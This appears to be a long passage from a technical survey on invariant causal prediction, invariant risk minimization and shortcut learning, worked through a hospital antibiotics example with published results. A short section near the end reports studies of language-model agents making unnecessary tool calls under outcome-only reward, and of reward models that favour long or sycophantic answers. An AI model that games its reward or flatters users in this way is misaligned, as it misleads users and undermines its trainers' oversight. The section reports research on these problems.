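ICP accepts or rejects each set and reports only what the accepted sets have in common. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead give each set S a probability of being the invariant set. Their method, Bayesian invariant prediction (BIP), begins with a prior probability for each set and multiplies it by

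∏ g(y|s) / p_e(y|s), taken over all patients.

Here y is a patient's severity and s is the patient's values for the features in S. The numerator is the probability density of y under a single rule for all hospitals, and the denominator is its density under the rule for the patient's own hospital. If S is invariant, the two rules are the same and the ratio is 1. If not, the product shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows.

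With 500 patients at each of our two hospitals and Gaussian regressions for both rules, the product for {X2} would typically be about one in a billion. BIP would therefore easily exclude {X2}, which ICP's faster test often accepts.

Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true invariant set as the data grow, but only if there is exactly one such set. Our example has two, {X1} and {X1, X2}. Even if we knew all the distributions exactly, the ratio would be 1 for both. With equal prior probabilities, each would end up with a probability of 1/2, however many patients we had.

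The probabilities can still be informative in such cases. X1 belongs to both sets, so the invariant set includes it with probability 1, and it includes X2 with probability 1/2. In the crowding example, {X0}, {X1} and {X0, X1} are all invariant and would each get a probability of 1/3. Crowding and exposure would then each have a 2/3 probability of being included, whereas ICP returns the empty set. But these are not probabilities of being a cause, and Wu and colleagues deliberately define their model without reference to causality.

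Exact calculation requires going through all 2^p subsets of p features, so Wu and colleagues also offer an approximation, BIP-VI, which learns one inclusion probability per feature. They applied it to all 6,169 features in a yeast dataset and report that it was more accurate than the existing methods they tested, which needed the features narrowed down first.

### Why the search is hard

The shortcut that finds the minimal stable set with one comparison per feature does not work for invariant sets. An exhaustive search over 30 features has to check more than a billion subsets.

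Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, show that probably no fast method always works. They consider a simplified problem with two environments, linear regression and exactly known covariances, where the task is only to decide whether some set of features has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. They prove that this problem is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that always solved it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

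The proof starts from one of these problems, 3SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. Gu and colleagues convert each formula into a pair of environments that have a suitable set of features exactly when the formula can be made true. Finding the right set remains hard even if the data are guaranteed to identify it.

More data do not remove this obstacle, because the problem is hard even when the covariances are known exactly. Accepting approximately correct coefficients does not remove it either. Gu and colleagues show that if no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, as is commonly believed, the estimation error of any fast algorithm may shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. In this respect, finding invariant sets is harder than finding a small set of useful predictors, for which fast methods such as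 Lasso can guarantee reasonable predictions under mild conditions.

The result concerns the worst case, and many real problems may be easier. Analysts can also restrict the search. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidate causes for each gene, then tested only the 176 subsets containing at most three of them. However, ICP then cannot find a cause that the first step discarded.

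Another option is to replace the search with a penalty, as in the invariant risk minimization of Arjovsky and colleagues. Gu and colleagues propose a linear version, which minimises

average squared error + γ · Σ w_j |β_j|,

where β_j is the coefficient of feature j, and w_j is larger if including that feature can make the predictions vary more between environments. With γ = 0, this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ increases, the solution moves gradually towards the invariant one, so the analyst can choose a compromise.

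The weights w_j are now the hard part to calculate. A setting k limits how much computation goes into them, and a small k is enough if the relations among the variables are simple in a certain sense. Raising k to the total number of features removes the need for this assumption, but the calculation then again takes too much computation when there are many features.

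## What a limited set of training environments cannot rule out

Suppose the training hospitals differ only in how much exposure varies among their patients, and a = 1 at all of them. As before, {X1, X2} is the most accurate invariant set, with a mean squared error of 1/2. But if a new hospital gives antibiotics regardless of severity (a = 0), the rule (X1 + X2)/2 has an error of 1.5, while X1 alone still has an error of 1.

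The training data are the same whether or not a changes later, so no test on data from these hospitals can distinguish the two situations, however much data there is. Invariance in training shows only that a feature set is stable under the changes in the training environments.

In this case, X2 is a *training-only invariant feature*. It belongs to a set that is invariant across the training environments but not across later ones. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call such features "spurious invariant features" in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*.

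Using such a feature can improve accuracy. If exposure has variance 1 at the new hospital, (X1 + X2)/2 is more accurate than X1 alone when a is between about 0.4 and 2.6. The training data give no evidence about whether a will stay in that range.

### Which differences the environments must contain

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates two requirements that researchers often combine by asking for "sufficiently diverse" environments. Both assume that the equation for Y is the same everywhere:

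- **Descendant activation.** If a set contains a direct or indirect effect of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.
- **Parent activation.** If a set leaves out a direct cause of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.

If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects of Y. The set of direct causes is then the only minimal invariant set. In the three-variable example, either requirement can fail without the other:

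| Hospitals differ in | Invariant sets | Minimal invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} |
| Prescribing only | Empty set, {X1} | Empty set |
| Exposure and prescribing | {X1} | {X1} |

In the first row, descendant activation fails because no hospital changes a. In the second, parent activation fails because severity has the same distribution everywhere, so an analyst can leave out exposure without breaking invariance.

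*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions and adds that other features must not exactly compensate for a missing cause. All these conditions are hard to check. To confirm descendant activation, for example, an analyst would have to know which features are effects of Y, and that is part of what the analyst wants to find out.

An additional environment can narrow several invariant feature sets to one if it changes the right thing. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, two sets were invariant across two environments, and adding a third environment left only one. In one of these simulations the larger set remained, so it isn't safe to prefer the smaller set by default.

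### Invariant risk minimization

Unlike invariant causal prediction, the *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) of Arjovsky and colleagues does not select from the recorded features. It learns a representation Φ(X), which can be any function of the features, and a rule w that predicts Y from it. IRM minimises

Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments,

subject to the constraint that w is the best rule for Φ(X) in every training environment. Here R_e is the average error in environment e. With mean squared error and no restriction on w, the constraint means that E[Y|Φ(X)] is the same in all training environments, wherever their values of Φ(X) overlap.

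The constraint can identify an effect of Y even when the value of a never changes. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, the best weight on X2 is 10/11 in the environment with variance 10 and 20/21 in the one with variance 20. Among linear rules, only X1 and the useless constant 0 satisfy the constraint, so IRM finds the causal rule with just two environments.

But if the hospitals differ only in exposure and a = 1 at all of them, (X1 + X2)/2 also satisfies the constraint. It has the lower error, so IRM selects it.

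Even when a does vary, two hospitals may not be enough. Suppose exposure has variance 1 at both, and a = 1 at one and a = 2 at the other. The best prediction from X2 − X1 is (X2 − X1)/2 at both hospitals. Its mean squared error is 1.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so its average error is 1, the same as that of X1. If exposure varied somewhat less, a similar rule would have the lower average error, and IRM would select it over X1.

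A third hospital with a = 3 rules this out, because the best weight on X2 − X1 there is 5/14, or about 0.36. For any linear rule that uses X2, the constraint is a quadratic equation in a, so at most two values of a satisfy it. So three hospitals with different values of a leave only X1 and the constant 0.

Two hospitals were enough for invariant causal prediction here because it tests only four subsets of the features, and both that contain X2 fail. IRM searches over every weighted combination of the features, so it has more wrong answers to rule out.

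### The general-position condition

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives conditions under which invariance in training guarantees invariance everywhere. It assumes that Y is a linear function of some hidden variables plus independent noise e. The d recorded features are linear mixtures of these variables and others whose relationship to Y may differ between environments.

The theorem covers linear representations of rank r, meaning that Φ(X) contains r independent combinations of the features. It requires the training environments to be in *linear general position*:

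- There are more than d − r + d/r of them.
- For every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xe] from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions.

To interpret the second requirement, take a rule whose weights differ from the causal weights by x. The vector E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xe] describes how fitting an environment's data would change this rule. If the changes are in similar directions across all the environments, or are all zero, the environments may fail to rule out some wrong rules.

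This happens when the hospitals differ only in exposure. The rule (X1 + X2)/2, which differs from the causal rule by x = (−1/2, 1/2), is already the best rule at every hospital. The condition's vector is therefore zero at each one, and adding more such hospitals never satisfies the condition.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost all sets of environments satisfy the second requirement, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero. This is reassuring if the environments differ in arbitrary ways. But hospitals that follow the same prescribing guideline are an exception, and it is not unusual for hospitals to share a guideline.

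The required number of environments can also be large. With 100 features, the theorem requires more than 52 environments if r = 50 and more than 100 if r = 10. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. In their simulations with 20 features, half of them causal, and only three environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary regression and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for non-linear representations.

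### One environment more than there are changeable features

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a simpler threshold for classification. In their model, the outcome Y is 1 or −1. Some hidden features have the same relationship with Y in every environment, while d_e others have averages that depend on both Y and the environment. The input is a function of all these features, and the learner has unlimited data from E training environments.

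If this function is linear and E > d_e, every useful linear rule that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features, except in some degenerate cases. If E ≤ d_e and the averages of the environment-dependent features are linearly independent across environments, a rule that uses some of those features also satisfies the constraint, and it has lower training error than the best invariant rule.

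A small example shows how such a rule arises. Suppose that half the patients have an infection, and that a score for lung shadows averages 1 with the infection and −1 without it. The records also contain antibiotics and fluids, measured from their averages:

- At the first hospital, antibiotics average 1.5 with the infection and −1.5 without it, and fluids average 0.5 and −0.5.
- At the second, antibiotics average 0.5 and −0.5, and fluids 1.5 and −1.5.

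All the noise is independent, with variance 1. Each treatment's relationship with the infection differs between the two hospitals, but at both, the treatments' sum averages 2 in patients with the infection and −2 in patients without it, so the sum passes as an invariant feature. The table shows the share of patients misclassified by the best training rule, including at a new hospital that gives both treatments regardless of infection.

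| What the rule uses | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow score | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of treatments | 8% | 50% |
| Both | 4% | 28% |

IRM selects the rule in the last row because the sum adds information about the infection and the constraint does not exclude it. The sum behaves the same way at both hospitals, so methods that also require equal error rates would not exclude it either. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their results extend to several such alternatives to IRM.

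The middle row illustrates another of their theorems. When E ≤ d_e, a rule that uses only environment-dependent features can satisfy the constraint and be more accurate in training than the best invariant rule, if those features are predictive enough.

Finding a combination of d_e features that behaves the same way in E environments requires solving E equations with d_e unknowns. With two treatments and two hospitals, a solution exists. Adding a third hospital usually eliminates this solution, unless each treatment averages 1 and −1 there, because the sums would again be 2 and −2.

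Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environment-dependent features than there are training environments. With two training hospitals, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, Rosenfeld's guarantee would cover only one such feature. Hospitals can differ in many ways, including their scanners, their labelling and the metal tokens visible in their X-rays.

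### Non-linear rules

If the rule may be non-linear, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves differently in two regions:

1. For inputs whose environment-dependent features are close to those of a training environment, it uses only the invariant features.
2. For all other inputs, it uses every feature, just as ordinary training would.

The predictor is like a network that uses the lungs when an X-ray resembles those from the training hospitals, and uses the token otherwise. Almost all training inputs are of the first kind. With 100 environment-dependent features of variance 1, fewer than four training cases in a million need to be of the second kind. IRM's penalty is then almost zero, and the number of cases needed to distinguish this predictor from the invariant one grows exponentially with the number of environment-dependent features,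 d_e.

At a new hospital far enough from all the training hospitals, nearly all inputs fall into the second region. If the relationship between the environment-dependent features and the outcome is also strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong in about 97.5% of cases. This requires that the rule from ordinary training worked reasonably well in each training hospital.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would produce it. Ordinary training might well produce a simpler rule, but the protection would then come from training's tendency toward simpler rules, not from IRM's constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

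### When nobody recorded the environments

These results assume that we know which environment each case came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that without this information, even data from suitable environments may not identify the invariant features. In their example, Y and two features, X1 and X2, are each 0 or 1, and the pooled data look like this:

| Features equal to Y | Share of cases |
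|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only X1 | 11.25% |
| Only X2 | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two processes, each with two equally large environments, produce exactly these data. In process A, X1 causes Y and X2 is an effect of Y, while in process B the roles of X1 and X2 are swapped. The table shows how often each feature equals Y.

| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
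| A | X1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A | X2 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B | X1 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B | X2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Environment labels make it easy to see which features are invariant. Without them, the two processes have the same joint distribution, because in both cases X1 and X2 are independent given Y and match it equally often overall. An algorithm will give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, without labels, another process with different invariant features can always produce the same joint distribution.

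They tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits. In one version the digit's shape was the invariant feature, as in process A, and in the other the colour was, as in process B. In each version's test images, the non-invariant feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy, shape invariant | Accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
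| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL infers the environments from an ordinary model's predictions, and LfF concentrates on the cases that a simple model gets wrong. EIIL did slightly better than IRM when shape was the invariant feature, but failed when colour was. It succeeded with shape because its built-in bias happened to suit the data.

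Side information Z, such as the date or place of each observation, can take the place of environment labels. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses Z to divide the cases into groups between which the relationship with Y varies as much as possible. It then looks for features that predict Y in the same way in all groups. Z has to satisfy two conditions:

- Once we know the invariant features, no grouping based on Z tells us anything more about Y.
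- For every other feature, some grouping based on Z changes its relationship with Y.

Under some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to identify the invariant features. In the infection example, the date of admission would work if the hospital changed its prescribing habits over time and nothing else affected severity directly. But if prescribing never changed, the date could not reveal that antibiotics are unsafe.

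Z cannot be a direct cause or effect of Y, or a group label computed from the features and outcomes. A patient's record number would not work either, because a flexible enough algorithm could use it to put all severe cases in one group, and then even the true causes would no longer seem invariant.

The choice of Z affected accuracy in practice. In one test, models trained on data from other continents had to recognise types of land cover in satellite data from Africa. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure for climate to a violation of the first condition, because climate itself helps predict land cover.

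Another test involved recognising smiles in photographs of faces, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN did not receive the gender labels. With one other attribute as Z, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. With seven attributes, its accuracy was 67.3%. IRM, which did receive the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

### Environments that are almost the same

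Two hospitals may differ in a, but too little for a finite sample to show it. The best weights on X1 and X2 are 1/(1 + a²) and a/(1 + a²):

| a | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The weight on antibiotics hardly changes between a = 1 and a = 1.1, because a/(1 + a²) reaches its maximum at a = 1. An analyst who compared only this weight at the two hospitals would see almost no difference. The change is mainly in the weight on exposure.

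With 500 patients at each hospital and exposure of variance 1, the difference in the weight on exposure is 0.048, and its standard error is about 0.054. A test at the 5% level would detect it in only about one sample in seven. If the test also compared the other weight and the variance of the errors, it would still detect a difference in only about one sample in four. The analyst would need about 5,000 patients per hospital to detect the difference in the weight on exposure four times out of five. If the hospitals had a = 1 and a = 2, about 100 per hospital would be enough.

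Tests of invariance accept a set unless the data show that it is not invariant, so a shortage of data makes acceptance more likely. Invariant causal prediction reduces this risk by keeping only the features that appear in every accepted set. But an analyst who picks the most accurate accepted set will usually pick {X1, X2}, and its error at a later hospital with a = 0 will be about as large as if the training hospitals had been identical.

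Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, describe this effect with a separation parameter γ. It measures how much the average of an environment-dependent feature, given the invariant features, differs between environments. In the three-variable example, with exposure of variance 1, γ is simply the difference in a, so it is 0.1 for the similar hospitals and 1 for the others. If γ = 0, the invariant features can be impossible to identify with any amount of data. In one class of linear Gaussian problems, the number of cases needed per environment is proportional to

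1/(E · γ²),

where E is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the amount of data needed. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. However, Zhou and colleagues stress that a large γ is not enough on its own, because the environments may differ greatly in one feature and hardly at all in another.

A flexible test of invariance might also reject the true causes, even when the environments are diverse enough. Patel tried several designs for such a test, which should wrongly reject an invariant set 5% of the time. Two natural designs did so 49% and 100% of the time, and the best one still exceeded 5%.

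### Can we know how much more the features will vary?

Exact invariance is a lot to ask of real data. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore ask how much a feature that varies a little in training could vary elsewhere. They define two quantities for classification:

- The *variation* of a feature is how much its distribution among cases with the same outcome can differ between two environments.
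- Its *informativeness* is how much its distribution differs between outcomes, taking the environment where each pair of outcomes is hardest to tell apart.

An *expansion function* s connects the training environments to all the environments of interest. For every sufficiently informative feature, it must satisfy

variation over all environments ≤ s(variation over the training environments).

The function s must be increasing, with s(0) = 0 and s(x) approaching 0 as x does. A feature that hardly varies in training can then vary only a little elsewhere. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if such a function exists.

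If a problem is learnable and the classifier has a linear final layer, the worst error over all environments exceeds the worst training error by at most a constant times s(variation). The variation used here is the largest variation of any normalised combination of the classifier's features. In some constructed problems the gap is at least proportional to s(variation), so in general the bound can't be much better.

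In the infection example, the distribution of antibiotics given severity depends only on prescribing, so its variation is zero if the training hospitals have the same a. If a later hospital has a different a, the variation becomes positive. No expansion function allows this, because s(0) must be 0, so the problem is not learnable. Exposure, the true cause, does vary given severity if hospitals have different levels of exposure, so by this measure it looks less safe than antibiotics, which are an effect.

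Ye and colleagues looked for an expansion function in Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. They trained thousands of networks and measured about two million features. Some uninformative features varied little in training but a lot elsewhere, so no expansion function existed for the full set. When they kept only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15, they could draw one.

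However, they needed images from the held-out style to draw it, and someone preparing a model for a new hospital has no images from that hospital. Holding out one of the training hospitals would show how much the variation can grow, but only for that hospital. Another hospital could always require a larger s, so data can rule out an expansion function that is too small but can't confirm that one is large enough.

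Ye and colleagues call the function s unknown when they turn their theory into a method for choosing between trained models. They score each model by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments minus a multiple of its variation. The right multiple depends on s, so they use a rough estimate based on how much accuracy and variation differ between models. On three image collections, this raised average accuracy in unseen environments by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points compared with choosing by accuracy alone. *HYPO* (2024) uses their bound to argue for reducing the variation of features within each class. This makes the bound smaller if s exists, but it doesn't help establish that it does.

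To justify a particular s, we need either knowledge from outside the training data, such as a rule that limits how hospitals may prescribe, or an assumption that safe and unsafe features differ in some measurable way. Nguyen and colleagues assume that, among cases with the same outcome, the true invariant features have lower entropy than the unsafe ones, meaning their values are less unpredictable. They add an entropy penalty to IRM and prove that, if the learned feature is a linear mixture of the two kinds, a suitable limit on entropy leaves only the true invariant features.

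Their proof also assumes that both kinds of features have the same variance given the outcome. Two Gaussian features with the same variance have the same entropy, so the method cannot separate exposure from antibiotics in the three-variable example. The assumption could be wrong for X-rays, because pneumonia can look quite different between patients, while a hospital's metal tokens probably look much the same.

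## How training lets in features that fail later, and how to detect them

At a hospital with a = 1, the best prediction of severity from exposure and antibiotics is (X1 + X2)/2. To find the error of this rule at a hospital with a different a, we substitute Y = X1 + e and X2 = aY + h:

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = [(1 − a)X1 + (2 − a)e − h]/2.

Since X1, e and h are independent and have variance 1, the mean squared error is

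[(1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1]/4.

| a at the new hospital | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Error of X1 alone | Error of the best rule for that hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When a = −1, patients with more severe infections get less of the recorded antibiotics, perhaps because doctors switch them to another drug. Antibiotics are then as informative as at a = 1, but the rule gives them a weight with the wrong sign. Its error is 3.5, whereas predicting the average severity for everyone gives an error of 2. Tests on new patients from the training hospitals would not reveal this failure, because the error there stays at 0.5.

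If a = 1 at every training hospital, the training data cannot rule out X2. Training can also let in unreliable features even when the environments differ enough to expose them.

### The penalty that replaces the invariance constraint

The constraint in invariant risk minimization (IRM) is hard to compute, because each candidate representation needs its own search for the best rule in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, *IRMv1*, which minimises

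Σ [R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1)²], summed over the training environments.

Here f(X) is the model's prediction, R_e its average error in environment e, and λ the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. With squared error, this means

E[(f(X) − Y) · f(X)] = 0.

IRMv1 checks one number per environment, whereas exact IRM checks whether the average outcome is the same in all environments at every value of the prediction. For linear rules in the three-variable example, the two checks give the same result, because average severity is proportional to the prediction, so one number describes the whole relationship. They can give different results when the features are yes-or-no.

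*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Y, X1 and X2 are each 1 or −1. X1 equals Y 90% of the time in every environment. X2 equals Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table shows the predictions when X1 = 1, and the loss (half the mean squared error) in training and in a new environment where X2 equals Y 10% of the time.

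| Method | Prediction if X2 = 1 | Prediction if X2 = −1 | Training losses | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on X2 even more than ordinary training does. Increasing the penalty weight λ makes this worse, moving the solution smoothly from the first row to the last.

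Adding more training environments of this kind would not help. Let β be the share of cases in which X2 differs from Y. The equation that IRMv1 checks is linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. The wrong predictor therefore always satisfies the equation, and IRMv1 selects it whenever its average training loss is lower than the right predictor's. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 would select the right predictor only if β averaged between 0.29 and 0.71 across the training environments.

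The damage in this example is limited. All three predictors have the same sign as X1, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time. But they differ in the probabilities they assign, which matters to a hospital that acts on those probabilities.

The failure was also milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images of digits. IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training in the setting above, and clearly better in Arjovsky and colleagues' original version, where colour was more predictive than shape. But Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings using results from the test environment. If they had used only the training environments, the resulting model would have been notably worse than always predicting 0.

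Enforcing the constraint exactly doesn't solve the problem either. In another example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the shares of mismatches by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might. The strict version of the method then returned the constant 0. Analysts therefore need a moderate λ, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one.

### A good fit makes the penalty small

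*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) identifies a more general weakness. Its Theorem 3.1 states that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared slope in every environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the slope can change.

The loss cannot be negative, so when it is almost zero, its slope with respect to w must be small. Otherwise, a small change in w would push the loss below zero. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has a penalty close to zero, whichever features it uses. If grass identified every cow in the training photographs from both countries, a network that used only grass would have almost no penalty. The theorem matters less when the outcome is noisy, as in the infection example, because no rule can then bring the loss close to zero.

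Yoshida and Slavakis tested IRMv1 on simulated data with five causes of Y, each with a true weight of 1, and five effects. The two training environments had different values of s, the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects. The first error below is the average squared difference between the causes' learned weights and 1, and the second is the average squared learned weight on the effects.

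| s in the two environments | IRMv1: causes | IRMv1: effects | Modified penalty: causes | Modified penalty: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.56 |

The errors grew as the environments became more similar. With the most similar pair, IRMv1's error on the causes exceeded 1, the error from giving them no weight. The modified penalty simulates environments beyond the observed ones by giving some training environments negative weights and penalising the worst combination. It helped in all three settings, but much less in the last.

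However, exact IRM would not have returned the causal rule in this experiment either, so the experiment does not isolate the fault in IRMv1. In the simulated system, a rule that averages the five effects and subtracts about 0.04 times the sum of the causes satisfies the exact constraint for every value of s. With the first pair of environments, this rule's average squared error is about 0.42, compared with 1 for the causal rule.

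In a test on images of coloured digits, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero by the end of training, but accuracy in the test environment was only 64.7%. Adding a term for how much the penalty varied between environments raised accuracy to 68.1%, although the penalty stayed higher than it did without the term. On two collections of more realistic images, IRMv1 scored 75.5% (PACS) and 58.4% (VLCS), compared with 76.7% and 57.7% for ordinary training.

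### Reliable and unreliable features in one number

The features that a neural network computes are numbers, and one such number may combine a reliable feature with a training-only invariant one. Nguyen and colleagues model this as

Z = p · Z_true + q · Z_train,

where Z_true is invariant everywhere and Z_train only across the training environments.

The rule (X1 + X2)/2 is a mixture of this kind. If its value is 1, exposure may be 2 units above average while antibiotic use is average, or the reverse. Someone who later learns that prescribing has changed cannot remove the contribution of antibiotics from this value, and has to retrain the part of the network that computes it.

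Features that are not invariant on their own can also become invariant when combined with the true invariant features. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, call this *fake invariance* and attribute it to having too few training environments. Antibiotics behaved this way at the two hospitals that differed only in exposure, where {X2} was not invariant but {X1, X2} was.

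Testing each feature alone can't single out antibiotics, because a true cause can fail the same test. Suppose age also affects severity and is unrelated to exposure. Among patients of the same age, severity then has variance 2 at the first hospital and 5 at the second, where exposure varies more. Age would therefore fail the test on its own, even though it is a direct cause.

Nguyen and colleagues add an entropy penalty to IRM to push q to zero. The right limit is the entropy of Z_true among cases with the same outcome. Nobody knows this value in practice, so they choose the penalty's strength based on accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where Z_train still helps prediction.

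The results depended heavily on the task. When each of the ten digits had its own typical colour in training and colours were random in the test, the new method reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for IRM and 60.3% for ordinary training. On a two-class version where the link between colour and label changed in the test, all five methods scored between 16% and 19%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On two synthetic tasks with six environments, IRM reached 86%, and the new method reached 84% and 90%. With three environments, no method exceeded 52%.

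### A shortcut that adds no information

Training keeps antibiotics as a feature because they improve predictions at the training hospitals. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training can favour a shortcut even when a reliable feature completely determines the outcome.

In their main example, Y is 1 or −1, and each case has 300 features:

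- One feature equals Y.
- One is a shortcut, equal to 10 or −10. Its sign matches Y in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases.
- The other 298 are noise.

A linear classifier trained on 1,000 cases with the usual method, gradient descent on the log-loss, classified every training case correctly, with a training loss of about one billionth. On test cases, it was right less than 40% of the time overall, about 90% where the shortcut matched Y and 30% where it did not.

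This happens because of how gradient descent selects among classifiers that all fit the training data. The *margin* of a case is Y times the classifier's output, so it is positive when the classification is correct. If a linear classifier can get every case right, training gradually approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every case a margin of at least 1.

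On its own, the reliable feature needs a weight of 1 to give every case a margin of at least 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough wherever it matches Y. Suppose it fails to match in only one of the 1,000 training cases. The classifier can memorise that case from the case's noise features. With a shortcut weight of 0.16 and tiny weights on the noise, all margins will typically be at least 1, and the squared weights add up to only about 0.05.

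Memorising is harder with about 100 exceptions, as in the experiment. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the classifier still depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if three conditions hold: fewer than a tenth of the cases are exceptions, there are enough noise features relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. The theorem gives no numbers for the last two conditions. They found the same problem when they penalised large weights and when they trained neural networks.

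The minimal stable set here contains only the reliable feature, because that feature determines Y, so the mistake is in the estimated set. But antibiotics would stay in the model even with perfect estimation.

Puli and colleagues therefore change the loss so that it falls as a margin grows towards a threshold and rises beyond it, which pushes all margins towards the same value. A shortcut raises the margins of the cases it matches and lowers the others, so it makes equal margins harder to reach. They prove that if all margins are equal and there are more cases than features, the linear classifier uses only the reliable feature. They also report less reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without labelling the shortcuts. But the argument applies only when a feature determines the outcome, and exposure does not determine severity.

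### Language models and reward models

Language models can learn shortcuts from small sets of examples too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a language model on 4,038 restaurant reviews, in which every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative review did. The researchers set aside 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. The model learned to predict a positive opinion when a review mentioned ambiance. In the training data, mentioning ambiance matched the label exactly, just as the ward score matched exposure, so only the reviews that broke the pattern could show whether the model used ambiance or sentiment.

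*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) finds a similar problem in language-model agents that can call tools such as a search engine. Their training rewarded only the final answer, and they learned to associate superficial cues with particular tools. This kind of reward does little to discourage unnecessary calls when the answer is still correct. The paper proposes an additional reward that depends on whether the tool was necessary.

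Shortcuts also occur in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training to reflect what people prefer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives answer length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as common examples. A language model trained with these scores may learn to write longer or more flattering answers. Ng and colleagues prove that a method can separate the factors behind real preferences from the misleading ones, under their assumptions about how the data arise.

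### Testing a trained model in another environment

Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, propose a test for whether a trained classifier relies on an unreliable feature. The test needs a *validation environment*, where the distribution of Y given that feature differs from that in training. The analyst groups cases by the classifier's prediction and tests whether each group has the same distribution of Y as it did in training.

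In an experiment on coloured digits, the colour disagreed with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of validation images. With 200 validation images, the test rejected an ordinary network with a p-value close to zero.

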